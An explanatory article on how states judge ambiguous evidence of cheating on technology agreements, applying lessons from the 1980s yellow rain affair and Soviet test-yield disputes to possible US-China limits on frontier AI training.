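# Ambiguous evidence and false alarms of cheating on technology agreements, from yellow rain to AI slowdown proposals

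## What counts as ambiguous evidence and as a false alarm?

States that agree to limit a technology usually have to judge from outside, on incomplete evidence, whether the other side is complying. Suppose two countries have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. A satellite belonging to one of them photographs a building in the other that is several football fields long, with a new electrical substation beside it and rows of cooling units on the roof. The building is not on any list the second country has provided. It could hold a forbidden training run. It could also hold computers that answer customers' questions, which the agreement allows, or a cryptocurrency mine, which the agreement does not cover.

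The photograph is ambiguous evidence, meaning an observation that either a breach or lawful conduct could plausibly have produced. If the first country announces a breach and the building turns out to be a bitcoin mine, the announcement was a false alarm, a finding or accusation of a breach when none took place. If the first country does nothing and the building does contain the forbidden model, the result is a missed violation, a real breach that goes unnoticed or that the other party accepts as lawful. Arms control has produced long disputes over which of these had happened, including the "yellow rain" affair of the 1980s, when the United States charged the Soviet Union and its allies with using toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. A slowdown agreement, in which states or companies agree to limit the pace or scale of frontier AI development, would probably produce more such disputes.

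Whether a photograph is ambiguous depends partly on the rule it is used to check. If the two countries had banned large unlisted buildings of this type, regardless of their use, the same image would be close to proof of a violation. It is ambiguous here because the rule covers what the computers are doing, and the roof looks the same whatever they are doing.

### Training, inference and the counting of operations

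An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those numbers. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests or do tasks. Both need AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity and cooling. Many of the chips can do either job, so an operator can often switch from one to the other without altering the building.

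Engineers count training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to a training run or model. In a hypothetical case, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A hundred thousand chips would do 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second and cross the threshold in about 29 days. Ten thousand chips would take about 290 days, but in a far less conspicuous building. A hundred thousand chips running inference for 29 days could do a comparable number of operations without breaking any rule. The size of the building and the total amount of computing therefore narrow the possibilities, but they don't establish whether a rule was broken.

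### Four steps from a picture to a response

The claim "Satellites caught them cheating" combines at least three different steps, and a government that makes it has usually begun a fourth.

The first step is monitoring, which means collecting observations about what a party does. A state can do much of this by national technical means, its own remote monitoring with tools such as satellites and seismometers, which needs no access to the other side's sites. Even at this step, an analyst may misdate an image or misread a heat measurement. Clouds or camouflage may also hide a building altogether, in which case the state misses any violation there and has no evidence to argue about.

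Once analysts have found a building and seen that it gives off heat, they still have to identify what it is used for. This step reportedly went wrong in the spring of 2026. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article that retells a CNN investigation, an intelligence analyst with US special operations forces used an AI chatbot in a routine analysis of a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot generated a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was wrong. The account is second-hand, CNN had four sources for it, and the Pentagon declined to comment, so it deserves some caution. But misidentifying the cargo of a real ship is a familiar kind of error.

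Verification is the use of monitoring to judge whether a party is complying with a rule, so the rule has to be precise enough to judge by. If inspectors find a model in training, they still have to establish how many FLOP the run will take and whether the agreement exempts, for instance, medical research. A recent example shows how loose a new rule can be. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. In remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of a "major military operation". If an AI system picked out a single truck for a drone to strike and nobody reviewed the choice, that would break a rule covering the first but perhaps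 not one covering the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

The last step is responding. A state that suspects a breach can ask about it privately, demand a challenge inspection (a visit to the suspected site), make a public accusation, retaliate, or do nothing. Even if it has made no mistakes up to this point, it may still fail by wrecking a useful agreement over something minor, or by failing to act on a serious breach because the timing is awkward. The response also determines how much harm earlier errors do. A mistaken identification may lead only to an embarrassing phone call, but in the cargo ship case it nearly led to an armed boarding.

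Small error rates compound across the steps. If analysts are right nine times in ten at each of the first three steps, and their errors are independent, they get all three right only about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an analyst who already expects cheating will tend to interpret the image, the activity and the rule in ways that suggest it, while one who expects good faith will tend toward innocent interpretations of all three.

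### Four outcomes

| | A breach took place | No breach took place |
|---|---|---|
| **The other party finds a breach** | Correct accusation | False alarm |
| **The other party finds no breach** | Missed violation | Correct clearance |

The table sorts cases by what was true, not by how well anyone reasoned. A government can reason carefully from evidence that points to cheating and still raise a false alarm. It can also make a correct accusation by luck, for example by misreading a photograph of a building that happens to hold a secret training run. Anyone learning from past disputes has to separate the quality of the reasoning from whether the accusation was correct, because a lucky accusation is a poor model to copy.

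There is also no category for undecided cases, though many disputes would stay undecided for years. A government may suspect a breach but lack the evidence to declare one. If the breach is real, waiting is in practice the same as missing the violation, for as long as the wait lasts.

With the evidence held fixed, the two kinds of error trade off against each other. A government that accuses on thinner grounds will miss fewer violations and raise more false alarms, and one that demands near-certainty gets the reverse. Only better evidence reduces both. The false-alarm rate is the share of lawful cases that a test wrongly flags, and the figure means little until someone adds the unit. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful observations. That sounds strict. But if a state photographs 200 lawful sites once a week, it makes 10,400 observations a year and can expect about 104 wrong flags.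 A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of lawful *sites per year* would produce two. (How far any one flag should raise the estimate of cheating is a matter of probability, and depends on how common cheating was to begin with.)

### Charges that resemble false alarms

Accusations are sometimes wrongly called false alarms, probably most often because nobody proved them. If inspectors never enter a building, the accuser has failed to show a breach, but the accusation could still be true. To establish a false alarm, somebody has to show what was in the building, or at least that no forbidden run took place there. Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that the accused cheated because nobody has cleared them.

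A false alarm here means an honest mistake, not a deliberate false charge. Officials who make a deliberate false charge know that the building doesn't violate the agreement, or avoid finding out, and they accuse for some other purpose, such as getting out of an agreement they dislike. Sharper satellites help officials who want to know the truth, but they don't stop deliberate false charges. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because an official may sincerely believe a charge but have checked it carelessly because it was convenient.

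A technical breach without military effect is a real violation that doesn't change what either side can do. If the agreement obliges each country to list its large data centers, leaving out the building in the opening case broke the agreement, even if the building was only ever used to answer customers' questions. An accuser could then, perhaps in the same speech, raise a false alarm about secret training there and correctly charge the country with failing to declare the building. It is hard to tell how much the omission matters, because a clerk may have forgotten the building, but a country that meant to cheat would also begin by leaving it off the list.

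Finally, the parties may agree on every fact but dispute what the agreement's wording means, which inspections cannot settle. For example, an agreement might set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and some months later trains the same model further with another 4 × 10^25. One government adds the two figures and concludes that the company has breached the agreement, while the other counts them as two separate runs, each below the threshold.

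### Where AI diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement that limits frontier AI, so neither can yet breach one. Leaders of AI companies called for a slower pace during 2026, and some wanted the two governments to act together. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told *Fortune* on September 12 that the two presidents should share the Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI, and that their countries should not risk losing control of the technology in a race to dominate it. "This is like a one-page document," he said in the interview, which *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) quotes. One page could state a limit, but it would hardly have room for the definitions and inspection rights each country would need to tell whether the other was complying, and researchers who have drafted verification schemes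 for AI have needed much more space.

By then, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' September meeting in Washington, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments had done little to prepare. They had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again, but AI became part of a round of trade negotiations in New York. China's Commerce Ministry still counts that round, between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, as the first dialogue on AI, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

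The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. It did produce a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each government can tell the other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "in November 2026". Yet the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These differences matter little today, but they might matter if the text included a compute threshold.

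According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described the dialogue in a November speech as a way to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. He said the two sides would share methods of testing models and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

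Even the incident channel requires governments to judge incidents and decide how to respond. In the Chinese commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian expected the November session to cover what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. Huxiu described an open disagreement over who decides that an incident threatens national security, and whether one side alone may set the threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

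The public record is ambiguous about whether the November session took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, reports Xi's call for coordination against AI safety risks but does not mention a session. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published on November 24, still listed the next exchange as planned for that month. This silence is about as consistent with an unpublicized meeting as with a postponed one.

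A binding limit does not look close. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Even without a treaty, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies on September 8 of distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US Commerce Department also tightened controls on advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had kept chip controls off the agenda of the September talks, and the new dialogue also avoids the distillation accusations, according to Huxiu.

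## What happened in the yellow rain affair?

The affair began among the Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands whom the CIA recruited from 1960 to fight the country's communists. After the communists won in 1975, many Hmong held out around Phu Bia mountain against attacks by Soviet-backed Laotian and Vietnamese forces. By 1983, tens of thousands had fled across the Mekong to refugee camps in Thailand. Some refugees told relief workers that aircraft had dropped poison on their villages. They usually described an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain when it hit the roofs and dried into sticky yellow spots, and they said people had vomited blood and died. Similar reports came from Cambodia after Vietnam invaded it in 1978, mostly from soldiers of the ousted Khmer Rouge regime, and from Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion of December 1979.

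By December 1981, refugees and resistance groups had reported 260 incidents and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos, and 124 attacks and 981 deaths in Cambodia, according to Tucker's *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (2001). No Western observer had seen any of the reported attacks. When the US embassy in Bangkok first cabled the Hmong accounts to Washington in September 1978, its staff described them as "raw information rather than confirmed fact", according to Meselson and Robinson's *The Yellow Rain Affair* (2008). The Carter administration protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union, and went public in 1980 after all three rejected the charge.

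### One sample and a speech

American experts could not identify the poison. The heavy bleeding did not fit any known chemical weapon, and army chemists found no trace of one in the samples. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, an army toxicologist, noticed that the symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, a family of toxins that some molds make on grain. She sent a leaf and stem from Cambodia, through a contractor, to a laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which reported finding three trichothecenes in them.

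Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson reconstructed the next four weeks from declassified memos in *Yellow Rain* (1987). Watson told the other intelligence agencies about the result on August 17. On August 31 the State Department asked her office to prepare it for release. She and her colleagues thought releasing it was "ill-advised" because nobody had repeated the test. Richard Burt, who ran the department's politico-military bureau, advised Secretary of State Alexander Haig to keep the news from the press for a few more days to give it the "maximum impact". Haig announced it in West Berlin on September 13, saying that the United States now had physical evidence of toxin warfare.

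That evidence was one analysis of one sample of unclear origin. A Thai officer had given the sample to an American official, and it reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water. The soldiers had seen neither spraying aircraft nor chemical shells. The embassy's doctor had examined patients from these incidents and thought that malaria, other natural disease and battle fatigue could explain their illness.

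If Haig was right, the Soviet Union had broken two treaties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making, stockpiling or transferring biological and toxin weapons, and trichothecenes count as toxins. Neither treaty let inspectors enter a country without its consent. The UN General Assembly had voted for an inquiry in December 1980, by 78 to 17 with 36 abstentions, but Laos and Vietnam kept the investigators out, so the investigators could do little more than interview refugees. In December 1982 they reported that they could not call the allegations proven, but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence.

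The American position had hardened by then. A national intelligence estimate of February 1982 called the case "thoroughly convincing", though it conceded that the evidence of a Soviet role was not proof in the scientific sense. Haig sent Congress a detailed report in March, and his successor George Shultz sent another in November. In 1984 President Reagan included the charge in his first report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance with arms control agreements, and the 1987 edition still included it.

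### The witnesses

Most of what the US government knew about the attacks came from interviews. State Department officers questioned 22 Hmong refugees in June 1979, and an army medical team completed 38 more interviews that October. A member of the army team told Barss that its task had been to identify the chemical agent, not to find out whether anyone had used one (*Epidemic Field Investigation as Applied to Allegations of Chemical, Biological, or Toxin Warfare*, 1992). The questionnaire reflected this task, and its first two questions were about the refugee's health before "this incident" and where he or she was when it happened. Hmong leaders in the camps picked the people to be interviewed and left out those who had seen no attack. Many refugees also thought that cooperating would help them win asylum in the West.

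An epidemiologist would normally check whether people exposed to the yellow rain were sicker than unexposed people from the same area. The army team interviewed no such comparison group, so its figures could not show that the yellow rain had made anyone ill.

Interviewing improved in November 1983, when a joint team from the Defense and State Departments set up in Thailand. The team re-interviewed earlier witnesses and looked for other people who had been in the same places. One man had said that he saw chemical attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have seen them while he was fighting in the distant jungle, he said that he had heard about them from others. Another man described gassings while he was in a group but denied them when an interviewer took him outside alone. A resistance commander who had lived for eight years on the slopes of Phu Bia, in the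 middle of the area where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, said that he had never experienced an attack or seen any sign of one.

The team did not think the refugees were lying. It reported that the Hmong tended to pass on what they had heard and believed as readily as what they had seen.

The re-interviews also weakened Haig's written claim that intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack. When the team questioned three families whose houses had stood ten meters apart, the families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. The Hmong reckoned time by seasons, so the exact dates in the early interviews had probably come from the interviewers and interpreters. Because fighting in the region was constant, almost any date would have matched some military activity.

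In November 1985 the team cabled Washington that the information on yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this assessment. Outsiders learned of it from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act.

### The toxin tests

The Minnesota laboratory eventually reported trichothecenes in five environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. A laboratory at Rutgers University found them in a yellow powder that an ABC News crew had brought back from Laos.

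The samples contained very little toxin. The highest reading was 143 parts per million of T-2, one of the trichothecenes, in a yellow powder labeled C-168-81. Tucker gives the lethal oral dose of T-2 for a 70-kilogram man as about 35 milligrams, so he would have had to swallow roughly 245 grams of the powder to reach it. This comparison is limited, because the fresh material could have been stronger and T-2 also acts through the skin and lungs. But one would expect a weapon that had killed thousands to leave a more toxic residue.

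At such low levels, a speck of toxin on glassware can produce a false positive. The Minnesota laboratory had handled large amounts of trichothecenes for years and had published more than twenty papers on that work in the previous four years. Chemists guard against contamination by running blank samples alongside the real ones, testing matched controls (similar leaves, or blood from similar people, with no link to an attack) and having a second laboratory repeat the analysis. The laboratory published little about its controls, and nobody had arranged for a second laboratory to check the result before Haig spoke.

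Other laboratories found no trichothecenes once they had developed the capacity to test for them. According to Meselson and Robinson, the US Army's Chemical Systems Laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks, all negative. Porton Down, the British chemical defense laboratory, tested about 50 environmental samples and 20 blood and urine samples, and a Swedish defense laboratory tested about 50 samples. Neither found any trichothecenes, nor did French government chemists. The army and Porton Down both had portions of sample C-168-81, in which Minnesota had reported its highest reading, and both should have been able to detect a few parts per million.

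Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. A researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory lent this some support by finding that trichothecenes vanish from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson answer that pure T-2 is stable, and that nobody has shown it would decay in the conditions in which the laboratories stored the samples. The dates also weaken the defenders' explanation. C-168-81 supposedly fell on March 13, 1981, and went to Minnesota seven months later. If its toxins survived seven months in the tropics and in transit, it is odd that they disappeared in the year or so before the army tested it.

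The blood and urine results have the opposite problem, because trichothecenes leave the body very quickly. Army researchers who injected monkeys with T-2 concluded that its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning only for the first six hours. The refugees had usually walked for weeks before anyone drew their blood. If a positive result was real, the toxin more likely came from a recent meal than from an attack.

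Haig had wrongly said that these toxins were not native to the region. Canadian scientists tested blood from 270 people in Thailand who had no connection with any attack and found trichothecenes in five. Porton later found them in Thai food crops. Watson objected that the Canadians' controls had eaten refrigerated food, in which the mold can make T-2, whereas Hmong villagers had no refrigerators. His criticism was fair, but the official case had been that the toxins could only have come from a weapon.

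Published accounts also conflict over the American control samples. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 internal army intelligence report that lists 146 people as controls, 24 of them positive. The report's author concluded that the blood and urine samples could not serve as evidence of toxin warfare. *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), by Katz and Singer, draws on the same agency's files but lists 146 alleged victims, 26 of them positive, and reports that every control was negative. If both counts of positives were right, the tests flagged 18 percent of the alleged victims and 16 percent of the controls, which are nearly equal rates. Because both accounts give the number 146, somebody may have mislabeled a group, but neither publication explains the discrepancy.

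### The bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put some yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American laboratories had been testing the material since 1979 without noticing this. Other governments then examined at least 100 samples of their own, and every one was mainly pollen.

American officials fitted the pollen into their theory. At a press briefing in November 1982, Watson said that victims first absorbed the toxins through their skin, and that after the liquid dried, the pollen carried toxins into their lungs as dust. She called it a "very clever mixture". The dried spots, however, did not tend to turn into dust.

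Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, read the transcript and started his own inquiry. He took samples to Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, who found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mix, even on the same leaf. A Soviet factory was unlikely to have used Southeast Asian pollen, and a spray tank would have given every drop the same mix. The grains were also hollow, as pollen is after a bee has digested the contents. Meselson and a colleague described the spots, which were two to five millimeters across, to the Yale entomologist Thomas Seeley, who identified them as bee droppings.

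Bee droppings explained the spots, but people could mistake them for a spray from an aircraft only if a great many bees defecated at once, and entomologists did not know whether the wild honeybees of tropical Asia did so. Seeley, Meselson and the Thai bee specialist Pongthep Akratanakul went to Thailand in March 1984 to find out. Near Chiang Mai, they saw huge numbers of bees leave their nests together and fly too high to be seen easily. The shower of droppings lasted several minutes and left hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The Defense-State team checked this the following month, and one shower fell on its doctor and Hmong interpreter. The bees were 40 to 50 feet up, moving at about 20 miles an hour, and the team could barely see them.

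People had made the same mistake in 1976, when villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu reported showers of "yellow rain". Some thought that aircraft were spraying poison and refused food and water that it might have touched. Scientists from Nanjing University found pollen in the spots and no illness among the villagers. In February 1982, residents of Ban Sa Tong, a Thai village near the Cambodian border, saw a high-flying aircraft and then yellow spots on the ground. The spots were almost all pollen, some samples contained traces of trichothecenes at levels normal for stored grain, and nobody fell ill. Canadian investigators later found a trichothecene-producing mold on a leaf from the site.

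Bee droppings explain the yellow material well, including the samples that refugees handed over as poison. They are harmless, so they cannot explain the sickness and deaths, and they cannot explain the reports of red or blue smoke. They also have nothing to do with Afghanistan, where nobody has reported such flights. Meselson therefore also suggested that people had eaten moldy food at the end of the dry season, when stocks were low, and had blamed their illness on the yellow showers, which came at the same time of year. Of the 26 positive biomedical samples, 23 dated from the end of that season. Tucker records a serious objection from Watson, who said there was no evidence of anyone in Southeast Asia falling ill from moldy grain. A simpler explanation may be that most of the positive tests were laboratory errors and that the illnesses had the usual causes among malnourished people under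 bombardment.

### Illness, defectors and missing weapons

Haig's report described a distinctive set of symptoms that pointed to trichothecenes, but Robinson and colleagues found the whole set in only 5 of 217 interviews with refugees. Only 8 percent of those interviewed mentioned bloody vomiting, and 10 percent mentioned bloody diarrhea. Very small amounts of trichothecene can permanently damage the cornea, yet hardly anyone reported eye damage. Between December 1983 and June 1984, the Defense-State team investigated 36 suspected attacks and found no medical confirmation of any. In the cases that Meselson and Robinson describe, the team's doctors attributed the symptoms to explosions, smoke, heat or exhaustion.

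CIA employees also performed a field autopsy on a Khmer Rouge soldier, and the Minnesota and Rutgers laboratories both reported high levels of trichothecenes in his tissues. The toxins were most concentrated in his stomach and intestines, as one would expect if he had eaten contaminated food. Defenders of the charge argued that he could have breathed in large droplets and then swallowed them.

The most detailed account from a defector came from a Lao pilot who had fired rockets at Hmong targets and "surmised" that their colored smoke was poison. A US Air Force pilot who interviewed him a second time, after someone else had conducted the first interview, thought it very unlikely that the rockets had held a chemical agent and suspected that they had scattered small metal darts. Haig's report used the first interview, although the second had reached Washington by cable more than a year earlier.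 Other defectors spoke of Soviet advisers handling chemical weapons. But a retired CIA officer who had worked in the region from 1981 to 1983 wrote that he and his colleagues had debriefed hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers, some from battles where chemical attacks had supposedly taken place, and that none knew anything about yellow rain.

Nobody ever recovered a chemical munition or a contaminated fragment, though Hmong refugees brought out dozens of samples of yellow spots. More than half of the 60 interviews summarized in Haig's report mentioned rockets. Based on the quantities of comparable poisons that armies have used, Meselson and Robinson estimate that many of the alleged attacks would have needed several tons of toxin each. Rockets carrying that much toxin would have left casings and duds all over the hills.

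### Those who still think there were attacks

Gary Crocker, who led the State Department's investigation, still defended the charge in a 2012 interview, excerpts of which were edited by Zadrozny. (Her introduction wrongly states that the UN found the accusations false.) Crocker points out that victims from three peoples in three countries could not have coordinated their stories. He also says that an ABC crew filmed one set of blood samples being drawn and followed it onto the plane, and that the blood tested positive. The filming makes tampering on the journey unlikely, but it doesn't rule out contamination in the laboratory or toxin from food.

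Katz and Singer made the fullest case, drawing details of 766 alleged attacks from 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They sorted the evidence into twelve blocks, such as medical records and toxicology, and ranked most of them by how reliable they were and how strongly they supported each of three explanations. On a scale from 0 to 10, deliberate attack averaged 7.64, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3. They concluded that someone had used lethal chemical or toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but that they could not say what the agent was or who was ultimately responsible. This is a much weaker claim than Haig's. Katz had said informally in an email to Meselson, *BW Attribution Project* (2006), that there had been some kind of attack, even if the agent was not T-2.

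Some of their points are persuasive. A quarter of the reported attacks involved no aircraft, and in Afghanistan only a fifth of the reports mentioned yellow. Between 1979 and 1982, refugee reports agreed with other intelligence, including known battles and flight paths, more than 60 percent of the time. But that is lower than Haig's "every incident", and the figure means little unless we know how often a randomly chosen date and village in the same war would have matched. In Afghanistan, a Dutch journalist reportedly filmed a Soviet helicopter dropping canisters that gave off a yellow cloud, but Robert Gates, then the nominee for CIA director, told the Senate in 1991 that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been false.

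The scoring is less persuasive than the individual points. Several blocks, including the attack data, the Hmong interviews and the comparison of stories across countries, rest largely on the same testimony, so the method counts it more than once. It also treats natural causes and mistaken belief as competing explanations, although the skeptics' account combines bee droppings, ordinary disease, battle injuries and rumor. Katz and Singer tested the method on Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law & Order*, and it produced the right answer each time, but the writers of those stories had made the clues fit together. Katz and Singer acknowledge that their rankings could be biased, and they published the documents so that others could redo the work.

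In a note that Cunnion forwarded in *The Yellow Rain* (2007), Meselson wrote that Katz was arguing "with little factual basis". The larger dispute is over the early interviews. Katz and Singer trust testimony from before 1983 more than later testimony, because by 1983 refugees knew that being a victim had advantages. Meselson and Robinson reply that the Defense-State team re-interviewed some of the same early witnesses and their stories did not hold up, and that the main change in 1983 was in the quality of the questioning.

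Hillmer and Yang, in *Ignorance as Bias* (2017), take no side on whether there were attacks, but object to the way scientists and journalists have treated Hmong witnesses. They cite a Hmong man who told a radio program in 2012 that his people harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked like. They also say that nobody tested whether the Hmong had mistaken bee droppings for poison. However, investigators did test this informally on several occasions by showing bee droppings on leaves to refugees who had reported attacks, and the refugees identified the droppings as the poison. Akratanakul, who studied bees for a living, said he had never noticed such droppings before the controversy.

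On this evidence, the charge that Soviet-backed forces sprayed trichothecenes as yellow rain was almost certainly a false alarm. We can be less sure that no chemical weapons were used. Meselson and Robinson accept that riot-control agents were in use in Laos and Cambodia. Tucker adds that North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces seem to have used an unidentified incapacitating chemical against American troops in 1968 and 1969, and that a similar chemical could have killed the very young and the very old. The Soviet Union did run a huge illegal biological weapons program, which a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had partly exposed, but nobody has found evidence that the program worked on trichothecenes. The US government has never withdrawn the yellow rain charge.

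### What went wrong, and what Tucker recommends

Haig's speech did much to bias the investigation. Officials had not asked the president's science adviser or the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence beforehand. After the speech, a negative laboratory result meant that the Secretary of State had wrongly accused a superpower, so officials had reason to explain such results away. Britain did not publish Porton's negative results until May 1986, and some people in Washington even took its silence as a sign that it had confirmed the accusation but was protecting its relations with Moscow. In 1994 three scientists at the army's own chemical research center called the affair "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation".

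These failures would have been just as harmful if the attacks had been real. Nobody had kept a record of who handled most of the samples or collected proper control samples, so even a correct toxin finding would have been open to challenge, and a real violation could have gone unpunished.

Tucker wants states to agree on investigation procedures before anyone makes an accusation, and to give the work to a trained team that is independent of the accusing government and can reach the site quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives inspectors investigative rights, including the right to enter hospitals and refugee camps and take samples. He also wants governments to reduce the scientific uncertainty as much as possible before they go public, and then to release the intelligence behind the charge, even if doing so compromises some sources. He observes that policymakers tend to drop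 analysts' caveats.

Tucker thinks the standard of proof should depend on what a government wants to do with the evidence. If it wants only to express concern or to justify a challenge inspection, it should be enough that a breach is more likely than not. If it wants other countries to impose sanctions, the evidence should come close to what a criminal court would require. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, told him that waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk, and that in intelligence matters "the world is not a courtroom". Tucker accepts that governments must sometimes act on uncertain evidence. But he thinks they should first reduce the uncertainty as far as careful work allows, and much of the uncertainty about yellow rain came from careless work.

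It is probably too late to resolve the ambiguity. Officials turned down Tucker's requests for the censored parts of the 1982 intelligence estimate, and Katz and Singer report that the blood, tissue and leaf samples no longer exist.

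## How did other disputed signs of cheating turn out?

Yellow rain was one of several charges that the United States made against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and some of the others were correct. The table lists six disputes in which one side saw an ambiguous sign of cheating and the other offered an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Accusation | Innocent explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
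| Strong seismic waves from Soviet nuclear tests after 1976 | Tests above the 150-kiloton limit | Rock under the Soviet site carries the waves better than rock under Nevada | Later measurements supported the innocent explanation |
| Tremor near a Russian test site, 1997 | Secret nuclear test | Earthquake under the Kara Sea | Almost certainly not nuclear |
| Anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Leak from a military laboratory | Tainted meat | A leak |
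| Large radar near Krasnoyarsk, 1980s | Forbidden missile-warning radar | Space-tracking station | The Soviet Union admitted a violation |
| Highly enriched uranium particles in Iran, 2003 | Secret enrichment | Contaminated imported parts | Mostly imports, but Iran had hidden other work |
| Two tiny tremors in western China, 2020 | Secret nuclear test | A small earthquake or other non-nuclear event | Open |

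### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT and roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two sides settled on this limit hurriedly. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency wanted 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty.

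American scientists could not put instruments at the Soviet test sites, so they had to estimate yields from far away. An underground explosion sends out P waves, which compress and stretch the rock as sound does air and pass right through the body of the Earth. Seismologists take the logarithm of the ground movement at each distant station, correct it for distance, and average the results to get a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield. Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the general formula:

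M = A + B × log Y + bias correction

M is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. A and B are constants that seismologists fit to explosions of known yield. The US government kept its values for A and B secret, but had derived them from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The bias correction accounts for differences in the rock beneath the test sites. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of a passing P wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies over old, cold, solid rock that absorbs far less. The same bomb would therefore produce a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test without a correction would overestimate its yield.

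A small error in magnitude produces a large error in yield. Suppose B is 0.75, about the slope seismologists later published for Semipalatinsk, and an analyst leaves out a bias of 0.35 magnitude units. The estimated logarithm of the yield is then too high by 0.35 / 0.75, or 0.467. The estimated yield is therefore 10 to the power 0.467, or about 2.9, times the true yield, and a lawful 150-kiloton test looks like one of about 440 kilotons. The waves are only about 2.2 times as large as the Nevada formula would predict, but the error grows in the conversion because, with a slope below 1, yield rises faster than wave size.

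American officials had seen the Nevada formula overestimate the yield of one of their own bombs. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

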